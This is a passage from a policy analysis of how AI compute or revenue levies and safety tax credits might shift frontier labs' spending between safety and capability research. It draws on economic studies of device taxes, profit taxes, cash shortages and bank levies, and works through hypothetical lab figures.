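How a compute levy affects safety depends on what it taxes. The table applies a 10 percent rate to four possible bases at the example lab. The calculations assume that final training runs use $2bn of capability compute and that chip purchases make up 60 percent of the cost of compute. Both figures are invented. The last row also assumes that the lab replaces its chips at a steady rate and bears the whole tax.

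| What the levy taxes | Tax due | Capability research | Safety research | Safety's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.20bn | Up 0.8 percent | No change | Down 0.8 percent |
| All research compute | $2.12bn | Up 8 percent | Up 6 percent | Down 1.9 percent |
| All compute | $3.32bn | Up 8 percent | Up 6 percent | Down 1.9 percent |
| Chip purchases | $1.99bn | Up 4.8 percent | Up 3.6 percent | Down 1.1 percent |

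For each dollar raised, a levy on final training runs favours safety most. Mowshowitz argued for taxing training in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written when GPT-4 was current. He would make the tax rise faster than the size of the run, because he sees the greatest danger in building ever larger models. He also argues that a fixed charge for each use of a model would encourage labs to build more powerful ones, since the charge matters less when the answer is worth more. He thinks large training runs would be easier to find and tax than everyday use.

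But a levy on final training runs would need a rate of 166 percent to raise the same $3.32bn as the levy on all compute. At that rate, a lab would have a strong reason to shorten its final runs and do more of the work outside them. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that safety rules that count only training compute often miss other methods that can use a lot of compute and make models more capable.

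It is also unclear what counts as training. When a model learns by trial and error, it produces many attempts at a task. Dean and Larsen class the compute for those attempts as internal inference, along with safety tests and the lab's own coding agents. A levy on training that excluded internal inference would leave much capability research untaxed, but including all of it would also tax the safety tests.

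A levy on all research compute avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't tax the compute used to serve customers, so it gives a lab a reason to move chips there from research. That could slow capability research, but it could also take chips from safety research. Taxing all compute at one rate removes this incentive. It also raises the cost of serving the example lab's customers by $1.2bn, which leaves less money for research unless customers pay higher prices.

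A worldwide levy on chips would fall mostly on companies other than the leading labs, including many that do no frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta was probably still below half.

If the levy applied only to new purchases, a lab that already owned many chips would have an advantage over one that still had to buy them. The advantage would fade as those chips wore out or became obsolete. Chipmakers might also absorb part of the tax by cutting prices. If they absorbed half, the levy would make safety research at the example lab only about 0.6 percent cheaper relative to capability research.

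## When other firms were taxed or short of money, what did they cut?

Economic models can show how a levy might change a lab's incentives, but not which budget its managers would cut. Economists have measured how companies in other industries responded to taxes on their sales, higher taxes on their profits and sudden shortages of cash. None of these studies covers an AI lab or divides research into safety and capabilities. The findings conflict on whether a small tax on sales reduces research at all. They are more consistent for firms that run short of money, which tend to cut research before development and to do less voluntary safety work.

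### A 2.3 percent tax on medical devices

The nearest match to a revenue levy on AI is a US tax on medical devices that ran from 2013 through 2015. Manufacturers and importers owed 2.3 percent of the wholesale price of products such as pacemakers and surgical tools, whether or not they made a profit. Like AI labs, device makers spend heavily on research. The same rate on the example lab's sales would cost $1.15bn, or 23 percent of its normal surplus.

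*Impact of the excise tax on firm R&D and performance* (Lee, 2018) compares medical device makers with other high-tech firms from 2006 to 2015 and finds that the tax reduced research spending, sales and earnings. An announcement from Lee's university, *Tax hurts investment in medical device research and development* (2018), puts the fall in research spending at $34 million, without specifying whether that is an average per firm or a total for the industry. A cut of that size would be large for many companies but barely noticeable across the whole industry.

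By contrast, in *The Impact of Non-Income Taxes on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, Huston, Wang and Wang found no significant fall in device makers' research, capital spending, jobs or profits. They matched device makers with similar firms elsewhere in the medical industry, which gave them 455 pairs of yearly accounts.

Earlier evidence was just as divided. *The Affordable Care Act's Excise Taxes* (Dao and Heim, 2017) describes a survey by AdvaMed, the industry's trade association, in which 31 percent of 38 companies said they had reduced research. Device makers were lobbying for repeal of the tax at the time. Silcox read the annual reports of the 12 largest companies and found that their research spending held steady between 2012 and 2014.

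Part of the disagreement may come from which firms the device makers were compared with. If other high-tech firms expanded their research quickly in those years, device makers would look worse by comparison even without a tax. Other medical firms are a better match in one respect, because the health reform that created the device tax affected them too.

Huston and colleagues left out the firms most likely to cut. They dropped 1,418 of their 2,147 yearly accounts from device makers, about two-thirds, because the firm had made a loss. They would have dropped OpenAI's 2025 accounts for the same reason. Their main comparison also covers only 2012 and 2013, so they could easily have missed a modest or delayed fall in research. The House of Representatives had already voted to repeal the tax in 2012, and a company that expected it to disappear had little reason to break up a research team because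 of it.

The two studies also disagree about who paid the tax. Lee says device makers could not raise prices, probably because large hospitals had too much bargaining power. Huston and colleagues infer from steady profits that customers paid most of the tax. The Congressional Research Service's *The Medical Device Excise Tax* had predicted that customers would pay most of it and that output and jobs would fall by no more than 0.2 percent, because the rate was low, about half of output was exempt and demand for health care responds little to price. If customers did pay, the tax gave these firms little reason to cut anything.

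When device makers did lose money, according to Lee, they cut selling and administrative costs but did not cut advertising or labour. They also sold more abroad, where the tax did not apply. So they protected some of the spending that brought in customers, even as their research budgets fell.

Profitable firms also saved on income tax. Huston and colleagues estimate that device makers' cash income tax payments fell by about five percentage points of profit relative to the matched firms, although this result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Firms with more market power did the most tax planning. The example lab has $3.85bn of surplus left after a 2.3 percent levy. Cutting its income tax by five percent of that surplus would save almost $200m, or about a sixth of the levy, without cutting any research budget.

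Other measures are inconclusive. Dao and Heim compared device makers with an average of other manufacturers whose past trends were similar. They estimate that the tax reduced device makers' shipments by almost $6 billion in 2014 and their workforce by 11,000. But they put the industry's extra tax bill that year at only $181 million, about 3% of the lost shipments. They also find that exports fell by $1.74 billion, although exports were exempt from the tax. Unless their data missed most of the tax, something else probably caused much of the decline.

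*The Impact of the ObamaCare Excise Tax on Innovation and Entrepreneurship* (Singh, Russ and Terzidis, 2015) examined more than 60,000 product clearances from 1996 to 2013 and found hardly any change in the tax's first year. This is weak evidence about research, because a device cleared in 2013 usually comes from work that began years earlier.

A tax of 2 or 3 percent on sales probably does not force large research cuts at profitable companies. The device tax is much weaker evidence about companies that are losing money, and no evidence about whether they would cut safety first.

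### When taxes on profit went up

There is more evidence on profit taxes, because US states change their corporate tax rates at different times. Mukherjee, Singh and Zaldokas (2017), in *Do corporate taxes hinder innovation?*, compared firms whose home state had changed its rate with firms whose state had not. They found that higher taxes led to less research spending, fewer patents and fewer new products.

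In a 2015 draft, Mukherjee and colleagues analysed 47,632 yearly company records from 1990 to 2006, a period with 32 state tax increases and 51 cuts. A tax increase of 1.5 percentage points led about 37 percent of affected firms to file one fewer patent within two years. The average firm filed about nine a year. They also compared firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which share a local economy but have different tax rates. The firms facing an increase filed about one fewer patent than their neighbours.

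In theory, a fully deductible profit tax should not have this effect. Limited relief for losses may be part of the explanation, because it makes risky projects less attractive. Mukherjee and colleagues found that firms took on fewer such projects after a tax rise.

A lab facing a higher profit tax might therefore drop some of its most speculative capability research. It would have less reason to cut discretionary safety research, because a project with no expected sales would produce no profit to tax. If this part of the evidence carries over to AI labs, this effect would tend to raise safety's share of spending.

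The effects of a tax increase may also be hard to reverse, because rebuilding a research team can take much longer than losing one. HKUST (2017), the three economists' university, reports that tax increases reduced innovation but tax cuts did not appear to raise it. In the 2015 draft, inventors left their employers within two years of a tax increase, but tax cuts took much longer to affect inventors. Atanassov and Liu, using a different method and a shorter list of tax changes, found that tax cuts mattered more, so the difference between tax increases and cuts is less certain than the overall effect.

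These state taxes were small for the firms involved. An extra 1.5 percent on the example lab's $5bn surplus would be $75m, while a 5 percent revenue levy would be $2.5bn. The levy would be 33 times as large, but there is no good reason to assume that its effect on research would be too.

A recent federal change took far more cash from companies. From 2022, US firms had to spread their deductions for research over several years instead of taking them immediately. Suppose a profitable company spends $100m on research and can deduct $20m a year for five years. At a 21 percent tax rate, its first-year tax saving falls from $21m to $4.2m. It gets the rest of the saving later, so it loses little in total but has $16.8m less to spend that year.

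Cowx, Lester and Nessa (2025), in *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D*, used the fact that the rule reached some firms before others because their financial years end at different times. They estimate that it raised affected firms' cash tax rates by 9.6 to 10.9 percentage points, an increase of roughly half, and they find that research investment fell. Since the rule mostly changed when firms paid, this suggests that companies respond to the cash they have in a given year as well as to the tax they will eventually owe. But delaying the deduction also made research itself somewhat more expensive, which a revenue levy would not do.

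### Research gave way before development

*Research and/or Development?* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2024) is the most useful study for thinking about a lab's safety share because it looks at how firms divide their R&D budgets. It uses confidential Census surveys in which about 1,100 listed US firms reported research and development separately. In these surveys, "research" means seeking new knowledge, and "development" means using existing knowledge to make new or better products.

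The study covers the 2008 financial crisis, when borrowing became difficult and expensive. Some firms happened to have long-term debts due that year, while others in the same industry did not. Suppose two firms each have $100m in cash, and one must repay $50m within the year. That firm has to find new lenders during the crisis or cut its spending. Firms had usually agreed their repayment dates years before, so the dates should have little to do with how promising their research looked in 2008.

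The gap in that example, debt due worth half of the firm's cash, is about one standard deviation in the study's data, a typical difference between firms. A gap of that size was associated with an 8 percent fall in combined research and development spending. Research spending fell by 14 percent, and development spending fell by 1.5 percent, too little to distinguish from no change.

Labour accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction, and the number of scientists and engineers fell too. The exposed firms did not catch up in 2009. Over the following three to five years, their new patents received 16 to 19 percent fewer citations, which suggests that some of the research they cut was useful.

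Applied research, which aims at a particular commercial goal, fell by at least as much as basic research, which has no immediate use in view, so managers did not simply cut whatever would take longest to pay off. Mezzanotti and Simcoe think competition is a better explanation. Development lets a firm exploit the technology it has and keep up with its rivals, so cutting it can mean losing customers soon.

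In support of this, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025) find that a company reduced its development spending as well when firms patenting similar technologies also had to refinance. Cutting development apparently seemed safer when competitors were likely to do the same.

Capability research at a frontier lab resembles development in this respect. A lab can lose customers within months if it falls behind on coding or reasoning, but it may lose nothing for years if it stops studying whether future models might deceive their developers. If managers respond as those in 2008 did, a levy that leaves one lab short of cash would reduce safety research most, while one that leaves every lab short would also reduce capability research. Even then, if a rich lab could pay the levy from its reserves, its poorer rivals would have a reason to protect capability research.

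The comparison is imperfect because labs also do speculative capability research, such as looking for entirely new ways to train models, and because some safety work, such as making a product reliable, is closer to development. The table applies the 14 and 1.5 percent cuts to the example lab under three assumptions about which work its managers would treat as "research". The proportions are invented.

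| Treated as "research" | Safety research | Capability research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of safety, half of capability | $1.85bn | $23.06bn | 7.4 percent |
| Half of safety, a tenth of capability | $1.85bn | $24.31bn | 7.1 percent |
| All of safety, a tenth of capability | $1.72bn | $24.31bn | 6.6 percent |

The safety share starts at 7.4 percent. It falls only if a larger proportion of safety work than of capability work looks postponable. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it.

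Mezzanotti and Simcoe cite two studies with similar findings. Czarnitzki and colleagues found that Belgian firms' research was more sensitive than their development to available funds. Krieger and colleagues found that drug companies invested in more novel drugs after receiving unexpected cash. In the 2008 data, however, chemical and life-science companies mostly avoided the cuts, while computer and IT firms, which are closer to AI labs, did not.

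Less money may also make researchers choose their projects more carefully. *Less is More* reports that financially constrained firms get more patents and citations per dollar of research. If that holds for labs, a 10 percent cut in safety spending might reduce useful safety work by less than 10 percent. But patents per dollar can also rise because a firm has dropped research that rarely leads to patents, which would include much safety research.

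### Injuries, debts and toxic waste

The closest equivalent to a lab's safety budget in other industries is usually spending to protect workers or neighbours. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates rose when firms took on more debt or lost cash, and fell when they gained cash. In a 2013 draft based on records from individual workplaces, they found that changes in cash mattered most at firms with more debt.

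The researchers measured injuries rather than budgets, so lower safety spending is their interpretation, though it fits the finding that injuries fell after firms gained cash. In Canadian Occupational Safety's *Debt linked to workplace injuries*, Wardlaw explains that a company with cash problems often pays its debts "at the expense of softer claims that are more difficult to value". Lenders notice a missed payment immediately, but a machine may run safely for months after its maintenance is skipped.

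These savings could cost even the owners money, since Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a firm's value fell substantially as injuries rose. Self-interest evidently did not fully protect the safety budget. Research into dangers from future models is even less protected, because neglecting it produces no yearly injury count.

Later work on loans reaches a similar conclusion. When a borrower breaks a covenant, which is a loan condition such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, the lender gains more power over how the borrower is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that pressure from creditors after such a breach made workplaces less safe. A lab that borrows to pay for its data centres could face the same pressure, even if its founders control the votes.

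Pollution is a better test of whether firms protect the safety work that the law requires. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) examined three events that changed US firms' access to money for reasons probably unrelated to pollution. When money became easier to get, firms released less toxic waste. Tight finances had a stronger effect where regulators enforced the rules less and outsiders watched less closely.

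Federal law requires more monitoring and makes pollution more costly for firms in areas where air quality is below the national standard. In a summary of their research, Xu and Kim report that plants in these areas release 30 percent less toxic waste on average than plants elsewhere. Other differences between the plants may explain part of the gap, but Xu and Kim also find that firms move money towards these areas to pay for cleaner operations.

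A lab could do the same with its safety budget. Suppose it spends $0.8bn on required safety work and $1.2bn on discretionary safety research, and has to save $200m. If it leaves the required work alone, discretionary research falls by 17 percent. If it also moves $100m into required testing to be sure of passing, discretionary research falls by 25 percent, although total safety spending falls by only 10 percent.

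The protection also depends on the penalty. Xu and Kim describe firms as weighing the cost of reducing pollution against what they might have to pay in court. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1m per violation would hardly protect a $50m testing programme by itself. Lost customers and damaged reputations may matter more. Unlike a factory subject to an air-quality standard, a lab can also rewrite the safety framework it has to follow.

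Two other studies also link easier financing to less pollution. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, found that factories released less toxic waste and took more steps to prevent pollution after a change in monetary policy made it easier for their owners to raise money. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that toxic releases fell after state laws made it easier for firms to borrow, and fell further at firms with long-term, environmentally minded investors. So owners' priorities influence what a company does with extra money, which may matter for a lab like Anthropic that has a stated public purpose.

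All three studies examine firms whose finances improved. A levy would make finances worse, and firms may not respond equally in both directions.

### Booms can be dangerous too

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, injury rates in US metal mines rose substantially and the mines broke more safety rules. If safety depended only on cash, it should have improved when business was good.

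If an hour's inspection stops a mine from digging ten tonnes of ore, it costs the mine $10,000 when ore is worth $1,000 a tonne and $15,000 when the price rises to $1,500. The higher price gives the mine more money to spend on safety but also a stronger reason to keep digging. Charles and colleagues also looked at events that brought in cash without changing the value of the next tonne, and found that injuries fell afterward.

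The mining industry showed both the price effect and the cash effect, and the price effect was larger. Labs face a choice like the mines' when they divide their chips between safety tests and customers. A revenue levy works like a fall in price, because the lab keeps less of each sale. If the mining result also holds in reverse, a levy could make a lab more careful on balance, even after taking some of its cash.

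This is the best evidence from another industry that a revenue levy might help safety, but it is easy to overstate. Metal prices often move much further in a year than the 3 or 5 percent that an AI levy would take. Mine safety also competes directly with the day's output, whereas safety research at a lab competes largely with capability research. The main reward for capability research may be years away, so a small tax on this year's sales would do little to make the next model seem less urgent.

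### A levy meant to make banks safer

After the financial crisis, many European countries introduced levies on bank borrowing. Unlike the taxes above, these were meant to reduce danger, by discouraging banks from relying too much on debt. *Can Taxes Tame the Banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2019) found that the affected banks funded themselves with more equity (their owners' money) but also moved into riskier assets.

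Suppose a bank owns $100bn of loans and other assets, funded by $96bn of borrowing and $4bn of equity. A 5 percent loss on its assets would wipe it out. If a levy on borrowing leads it to raise its equity to $6bn, it could survive that loss. But if it then replaces some safe loans with riskier ones and might lose 7 percent in a bad year, it is no safer than before.

In a 2013 version of the study, Devereux and colleagues found that the two changes cancelled out exactly for banks that started with little equity, while banks that started with plenty, and so needed the levies least, became safer overall. In their slides, they show that the results held after allowing for differences between regions and for new capital rules, which is some reassurance that the levies were responsible.

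A lab could also respond to a levy on one source of danger by taking more risk elsewhere. If a tax on large training runs led it to build smaller models, it might give those models more freedom to act without supervision, or release them after less testing. Neither change would appear in the safety share of its research spending. The comparison with banks has limits, because they were adjusting to a tax on their debts and had an established market in which to take more risk. Still, it is a good reason to judge a levy by its effects on other risks as well as on the behaviour it taxes.

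### Would a well-funded lab behave the same way?

The main objection to applying this evidence to AI is that the largest effects come from financially weak firms. Mezzanotti and Simcoe's result comes mostly from companies with high debts, little cash or low dividends, while companies with more to spare did not cut research in response to the shock. Injury rates rose most at firms with more debt. Anthropic looks very different from these firms because it has large reserves.

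The table gives a rough estimate of the difference. In 2008, having debt due worth half of a firm's cash was associated with a 14 percent cut in research. The table treats a levy like debt due within the year and assumes that a levy worth a smaller share of cash leads to a proportionally smaller cut. A 3 percent revenue levy would cost Anthropic about $2bn a year at its recent rate of sales. The other two labs are hypothetical and owe the same amount.

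| Lab | Cash | Levy as a share of cash | Implied cut in "research" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131bn | 1.5 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Lab with modest reserves | $10bn | 20 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Lab close to running out | $4bn | 50 percent | 14 percent |

These estimates are probably too high for an ordinary year, because they come from a time when firms struggled to borrow or sell shares. A lab with $4bn in cash and eager investors could raise more money, as OpenAI did to cover its losses in 2025.

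But investors' enthusiasm can fade for every lab at once. Many of the firms in the 2008 study had done nothing unusual before the crisis and had arranged their debts when borrowing was easy. Anthropic's long contracts for compute could put it in the same position if its customers left.

Suppose that in a downturn Anthropic's revenue fell to $50bn a year and its costs were $65bn higher than that, both invented figures. The shortfall would equal about half of its present cash, which by the same rough measure implies a 14 percent cut in research. A 3 percent levy would take another $1.5bn and add only about 0.3 percentage points to the cut. The levy would matter more if the downturn lasted several years, because the lab would have less cash left each time it paid.

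A company can also neglect safety without running short of money. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, Caskey and Ozel found that companies that just met or slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts had more injuries and illnesses at their US workplaces than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. This is probably because managers close to the target were trying to save money in ways that investors would not notice.

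That pressure will matter more to labs as they sell shares to the public. Interpretability research is easier to postpone for a quarter than a product launch, and outsiders would struggle to notice the delay. A steady levy need not make this worse, since analysts would include it in their forecasts. A levy whose rate rises with unemployment, as Casar's would, is harder to predict and could leave a rich lab just short of its target. OpenAI reportedly refused compute to its Superalignment team while the company was growing fast, so a shortage of cash is not the only reason a lab might put safety second.

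If a lab cut safety research in a bad year, the effects could outlast the shortage of money, as they did at the firms that cut research in 2008. Safety researchers who lost their jobs at one lab might join another, and the field would then keep their skills. If every lab cut safety research at once, more of these researchers would probably move to capability research or leave AI altogether.

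## Could a levy be designed to reward safety spending?

Lawmakers could design a levy that doesn't leave discretionary safety research as the easiest thing to cut, either by reducing a lab's bill when it does more of this research or by charging it more when its models are riskier. US tax law already rewards research, but it rewards safety and capabilities research equally.

### What US tax law pays for now

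Since 2025, companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research, including software development, in the year they pay for it, according to PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025). This ended the rule that had reduced firms' available cash since 2022. The deduction is the same whether a lab's researchers train a model to write code or test it for deception.

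The research credit is a second benefit, which reduces the tax itself and not just the taxable profit. Most technology companies use a version that pays 14 percent of qualifying research costs above half of their average for the previous three years, according to Compute Law Blog. A company that spends a steady $100m a year gets $7m:

14% × ($100m − $50m) = $7m

It must also reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit, as Thomson Reuters notes, so the credit's net value is about $5.5m. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, puts the total savings from the deduction and the credit at more than $100 billion in 2021.

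To qualify for the credit, a company must use experiments to resolve a technological uncertainty. According to Compute Law Blog, training a new language model typically passes this test. Most alignment and interpretability research should pass too, since it also consists of experiments with uncertain results. The test does not depend on whether the result makes a model safer.

The rules on computing power do create a small difference. A company can claim the credit for renting computers, but not for any computer of which it is the "primary user". OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to update this rule because labs often reserve whole blocks of chips for themselves. Leahey supports the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026), arguing that a company can reserve a machine without owning it in any real sense.

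If the example lab's spending is steady and all its research costs except compute qualify, its credit is $56m for safety research and $350m for capability research. If all its research compute qualified too, the credit would rise to $140m for safety and $1.75bn for capability. Capability research would get 94 percent of the increase. The present rule slightly favours safety research, because salaries are a larger share of its cost than of capability research's. OpenAI's request would remove that advantage.

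Meta already claims the research credit for AI chips. *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments* (Dina, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the company classifies its data centres as "pilot models" and the chips as supplies for an experiment. Meta's total research credits rose from $700m in 2023 to $3.9bn in 2025, which is almost twice what the example lab spends on safety.

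The tax office may not accept these claims. Ehsan (2026), in *Senators Want to Know Why Meta Claimed $6.6 Billion*, points out that the law doesn't count equipment that loses value over time as qualifying supplies. But he thinks Meta could fairly claim for some of the engineering, since nobody had built data centres of this size before.

### A credit needs a tax to reduce

A company that owes no profit tax gets nothing from a research credit that year. It can save the credit for up to 20 years, but the credit loses value with delay, and a lab that closes before using it gains nothing. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $100m credit used five years late is worth only about $62m in today's money.

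Extra deductions have the same weakness. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting a company deduct 150% of its safety costs. A profitable lab would save an extra $10.5m on $100m of safety salaries, while a loss-making lab would save nothing that year. The post ends with doubts about whether the idea is promising.

Congress could make a safety credit refundable, so that a company whose credit exceeds its tax gets the difference in cash. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* mentions this option for labs operating at a loss, along with letting them sell the credit to a company that owes tax.

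Another solution is to set the credit against a revenue levy, which a lab owes even when it makes a loss. In a loss-making year, a $1bn credit against profit tax would be worthless at first, but the same credit would reduce a $2.5bn levy to $1.5bn. This difference matters most for a lab that is short of cash.

### Eyal and Arbel's proposal

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), University of Alabama law professors Eyal and Arbel set out the most developed plan for using the tax system to promote AI safety. They argue that labs keep the rewards from powerful models while the public bears much of the harm if something goes wrong, so labs spend too little on safety even if their managers judge their own interests correctly.

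Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making models powerful than in making them safe. At Anthropic, safety's 6 percent share of research compute implies a ratio of about 16 to 1, near the bottom of that range.

The 2025 version has four parts. Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar, describes them in a review on TaxProf Blog.

Safety research would earn special tax credits, faster deductions or direct subsidies. Qualifying work would include alignment, interpretability, testing models against attack and training staff in secure design. A lab can already deduct all its domestic research spending immediately, so faster deductions would add little and most of the incentive would have to come from the credit.

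Customers could get a tax credit for buying AI that meets a recognised safety standard, much as some governments have rewarded people for buying electric cars. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives the example of a 10 percent credit on each token. If every model the example lab sells qualified, the credit would cost the public $5bn a year, two and a half times the lab's safety budget. Even combined with a 5 percent revenue levy, the credit would subsidise AI use overall, which could also increase the reward for capability research.

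Companies that failed to meet safety standards would pay rising tax surcharges. If their systems caused serious failures, they might also have to return earlier tax benefits, which tax lawyers call recapture. A lab that had received $1bn a year in benefits for three years could owe $3bn after such a failure. The money from these penalties would pay for independent safety research.

The 2026 version lists only three mechanisms: the research credit, the customer credit, and recapture that funds public safety work. This reflects its argument that rules restraining only American companies are hard to pass while the White House sees AI as a race with China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

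That is true only of safety work that already brings the lab some benefit. Suppose a $100m project would save the lab $60m by protecting its reputation. The lab loses $40m on the project without a credit and gains $10m with a 50 percent credit. A $100m project that brings the lab no benefit still costs it $50m after the credit. Managers would fund that project only if they valued the research for its own sake, though the credit would let them buy twice as much of it for the same money.

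### Why use tax instead of rules?

Eyal and Arbel object to ordinary regulation partly because it reacts slowly and companies can weaken it by lobbying. A tax credit can begin before anyone has written detailed safety standards, and Congress can make it larger or smaller as the danger changes. The government also has an agency that already checks research claims.

Arbel adds that nobody yet knows enough about making models safe to say what a good law should require. Paying for research could produce that knowledge for later laws to use. He also expects rewards to strengthen the people inside labs who already argue for safety, whereas penalties mostly encourage staff to meet the minimum.

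But companies can lobby over tax breaks too, and those that benefit from a generous one will fight to keep it. Xu and Kim's pollution research also suggests that legal requirements partly protect safety work when money is short, an advantage that a tax credit lacks. Eyal and Arbel present their plan as an addition to regulation, which is easier to defend than replacing regulation with a tax.

One objection to their plan is that rich labs do not need help to pay for research. Arbel answers with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money but were spending it on common diseases. After the Act passed, hundreds of treatments for rare diseases were approved. Similarly, he says, OpenAI had money but gave its Superalignment team only 1 or 2 percent of its compute instead of the promised 20 percent.

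The drug example is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the credit, because the Act also gave a successful company seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. A lab that found a better way to detect deception would get no such protection, and society would want its rivals to copy the method at once. Regulators could also count approved drugs, while safety research has no equally clear endpoint.

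Narotzki's review covers three practical objections: that tax officials lack the expertise to judge safety research, that companies will look for loopholes, and that labs might move to countries with weaker rules. Eyal and Arbel would begin with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine them. They argue that waiting for perfect measures would leave capability work with its present advantage. A credit gives a lab no reason to relocate, although the levy or penalties attached to it might.

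Labs might also relabel existing work as safety work to collect the subsidy. Arbel replies that labs already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety subsidy. But a lab that could collect $1bn for work it was doing anyway would gain without diverting any money.

### An offset at the example lab

Suppose the example lab owes a 5 percent revenue levy of $2.5bn and can subtract half of its qualifying safety spending from the bill, up to half the levy, or $1.25bn. The cap protects public revenue. Without it, the lab would pay no levy if it spent $5bn on safety.

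The lab already spends $2bn on safety, so it subtracts $1bn from its bill without doing anything new. If it spends another $0.5bn, its bill falls by a further $0.25bn and it reaches the cap. Beyond that, it pays the full cost of any extra safety research.

If the offset leads the lab to add the whole $0.5bn to safety spending, the public gives up $1.25bn in revenue, or $2.50 for each added dollar. If the lab adds only $0.1bn, the public gives up $1.05bn, or $10.50 for each added dollar.

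The offset might work better in a bad year than in these calculations. Under the plain levy, a lab short of cash might first cut $1bn of discretionary safety research. With the offset, that cut would raise its levy from $1.5bn to $2bn, so it would save only $0.5bn, while cutting $1bn of capability research would save the full $1bn. If the offset prevented the safety cut, the public would have paid $1bn to keep $1bn of research that would otherwise have been lost.

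After the $1bn offset, the lab pays $1.5bn, the same as it would under a plain 3 percent levy. But the higher-rate levy with the offset would give the lab a reason to protect and increase its safety spending. A lab with little safety research would pay more under that levy than under the plain one.

The offset would cost the public less if it excluded safety spending that the law already requires. If $0.8bn of the lab's $2bn is required, only $1.2bn qualifies and the lab starts with an offset of $0.6bn. If the lab then adds $0.5bn of discretionary research, the public pays $1.70 per added dollar. The incentive to add safety research would also last longer, because the lab would not reach the cap until it had added $1.3bn.

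But a lab covered by SB 53 could remove a promise from its safety framework and then claim the same work as voluntary. A fixed list of required tests would be harder to avoid this way.

The reward for safety spending is larger if a lab cannot deduct the levy from taxable profit. If the levy is not deductible, as in Schatz's draft, a dollar of safety research saves 21 cents of profit tax and 50 cents of levy, so it costs the lab 29 cents. If the levy is deductible, reducing it also reduces the lab's deductions, and the dollar costs 39.5 cents. The two versions would need different offset rates to reward safety equally.

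### Paying only for increases

An incremental credit pays only for spending above an earlier level. If the example lab gets 50 percent of any increase over last year's $2bn in safety spending, adding $0.5bn earns it $0.25bn. The public then pays $0.50 for each added dollar, instead of the $2.50 it would pay if the 50 percent credit covered all $2.5bn.

The known flaw is that spending less this year makes next year's reward larger. The example lab could spend $1.5bn on safety one year and $2.5bn the next, then repeat the pattern. It would still average $2bn a year, but it would collect $0.5bn every second year. The swings in spending would also disrupt its safety teams.

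A lab receives little for a lasting increase in safety spending. If it raises spending by $0.5bn a year and keeps it there for five years, it spends an extra $2.5bn and receives $0.25bn, all in the first year. This costs the public little, but 10 cents per dollar may not persuade a lab to hire researchers it will have to pay for years.

The current US research credit reduces this problem by using half of a three-year spending average as its base. A company that spends an extra dollar gains 14 cents that year, then loses about 2.3 cents in each of the next three years because its base is higher. It keeps 7 cents, so it still loses half of the reward.

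*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would offer a 25 percent credit to labs whose safety and security spending exceeds the previous year's. To qualify, labs would also have to publish their findings and maintain a public plan for managing risks. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

Haykel, who explains the proposal for the group, says the previous-year rule ensures the credit pays for new investment. In his example, however, a company with $40m of qualifying work gets $10m, which is 25 percent of all its qualifying spending, not just the increase. If that is how the credit works, the example lab would get nothing for spending $2bn again, but about $503m for spending $2.01bn. It could collect roughly the same amount every year by raising its spending a few million dollars each time.

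In the same example, Haykel treats the credit as exempting $10m of income from tax. At a 21 percent rate, that saves the company $2.1m, or about 5 percent of the qualifying spending. A normal 25 percent credit would save the full $10m. The table assumes a normal credit.

| Design | Public cost if the lab adds $10m | Public cost if the lab adds $500m | What the lab loses by cutting $500m instead of spending $2bn again |
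|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all safety spending, capped at $1.25bn | $1.005bn | $1.25bn | $250m |
| A quarter of all safety spending, if it exceeds last year's | $503m | $625m | Nothing |
| Half of the increase over last year | $5m | $250m | Nothing |

The last column shows a serious weakness of the two cheaper designs. A lab in a lean year will not increase its safety budget, so it expects no credit and loses nothing by cutting the budget. The cut even gives it a lower base for the following year. The offset is expensive because it pays for existing safety work, but this also discourages labs from cutting that work.

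Lawmakers could stop labs from manipulating the base by fixing it at what each lab spent on safety before anyone proposed the credit. But the base would become outdated as labs grew. If the example lab doubled both its safety and capabilities spending, it would receive $1bn for raising safety spending from $2bn to $4bn, even though safety's share of the total stayed at 7.4 percent.

A base that grows with the lab's research would avoid this. One version of the US research credit similarly links the base to a company's past ratio of research spending to sales. Suppose the example lab earned a 50 percent credit only on safety spending above 7.4 percent of its research budget. If that budget rose to $30bn, the first $2.22bn of safety spending would earn nothing. If the lab spent $2.5bn on safety, it would earn half of the remaining $0.28bn, or $0.14bn. The percentage would have to be the same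 for all labs, so that a lab that had always neglected safety would not get a lower base than its rivals.

### Do taxes and credits change what firms research?

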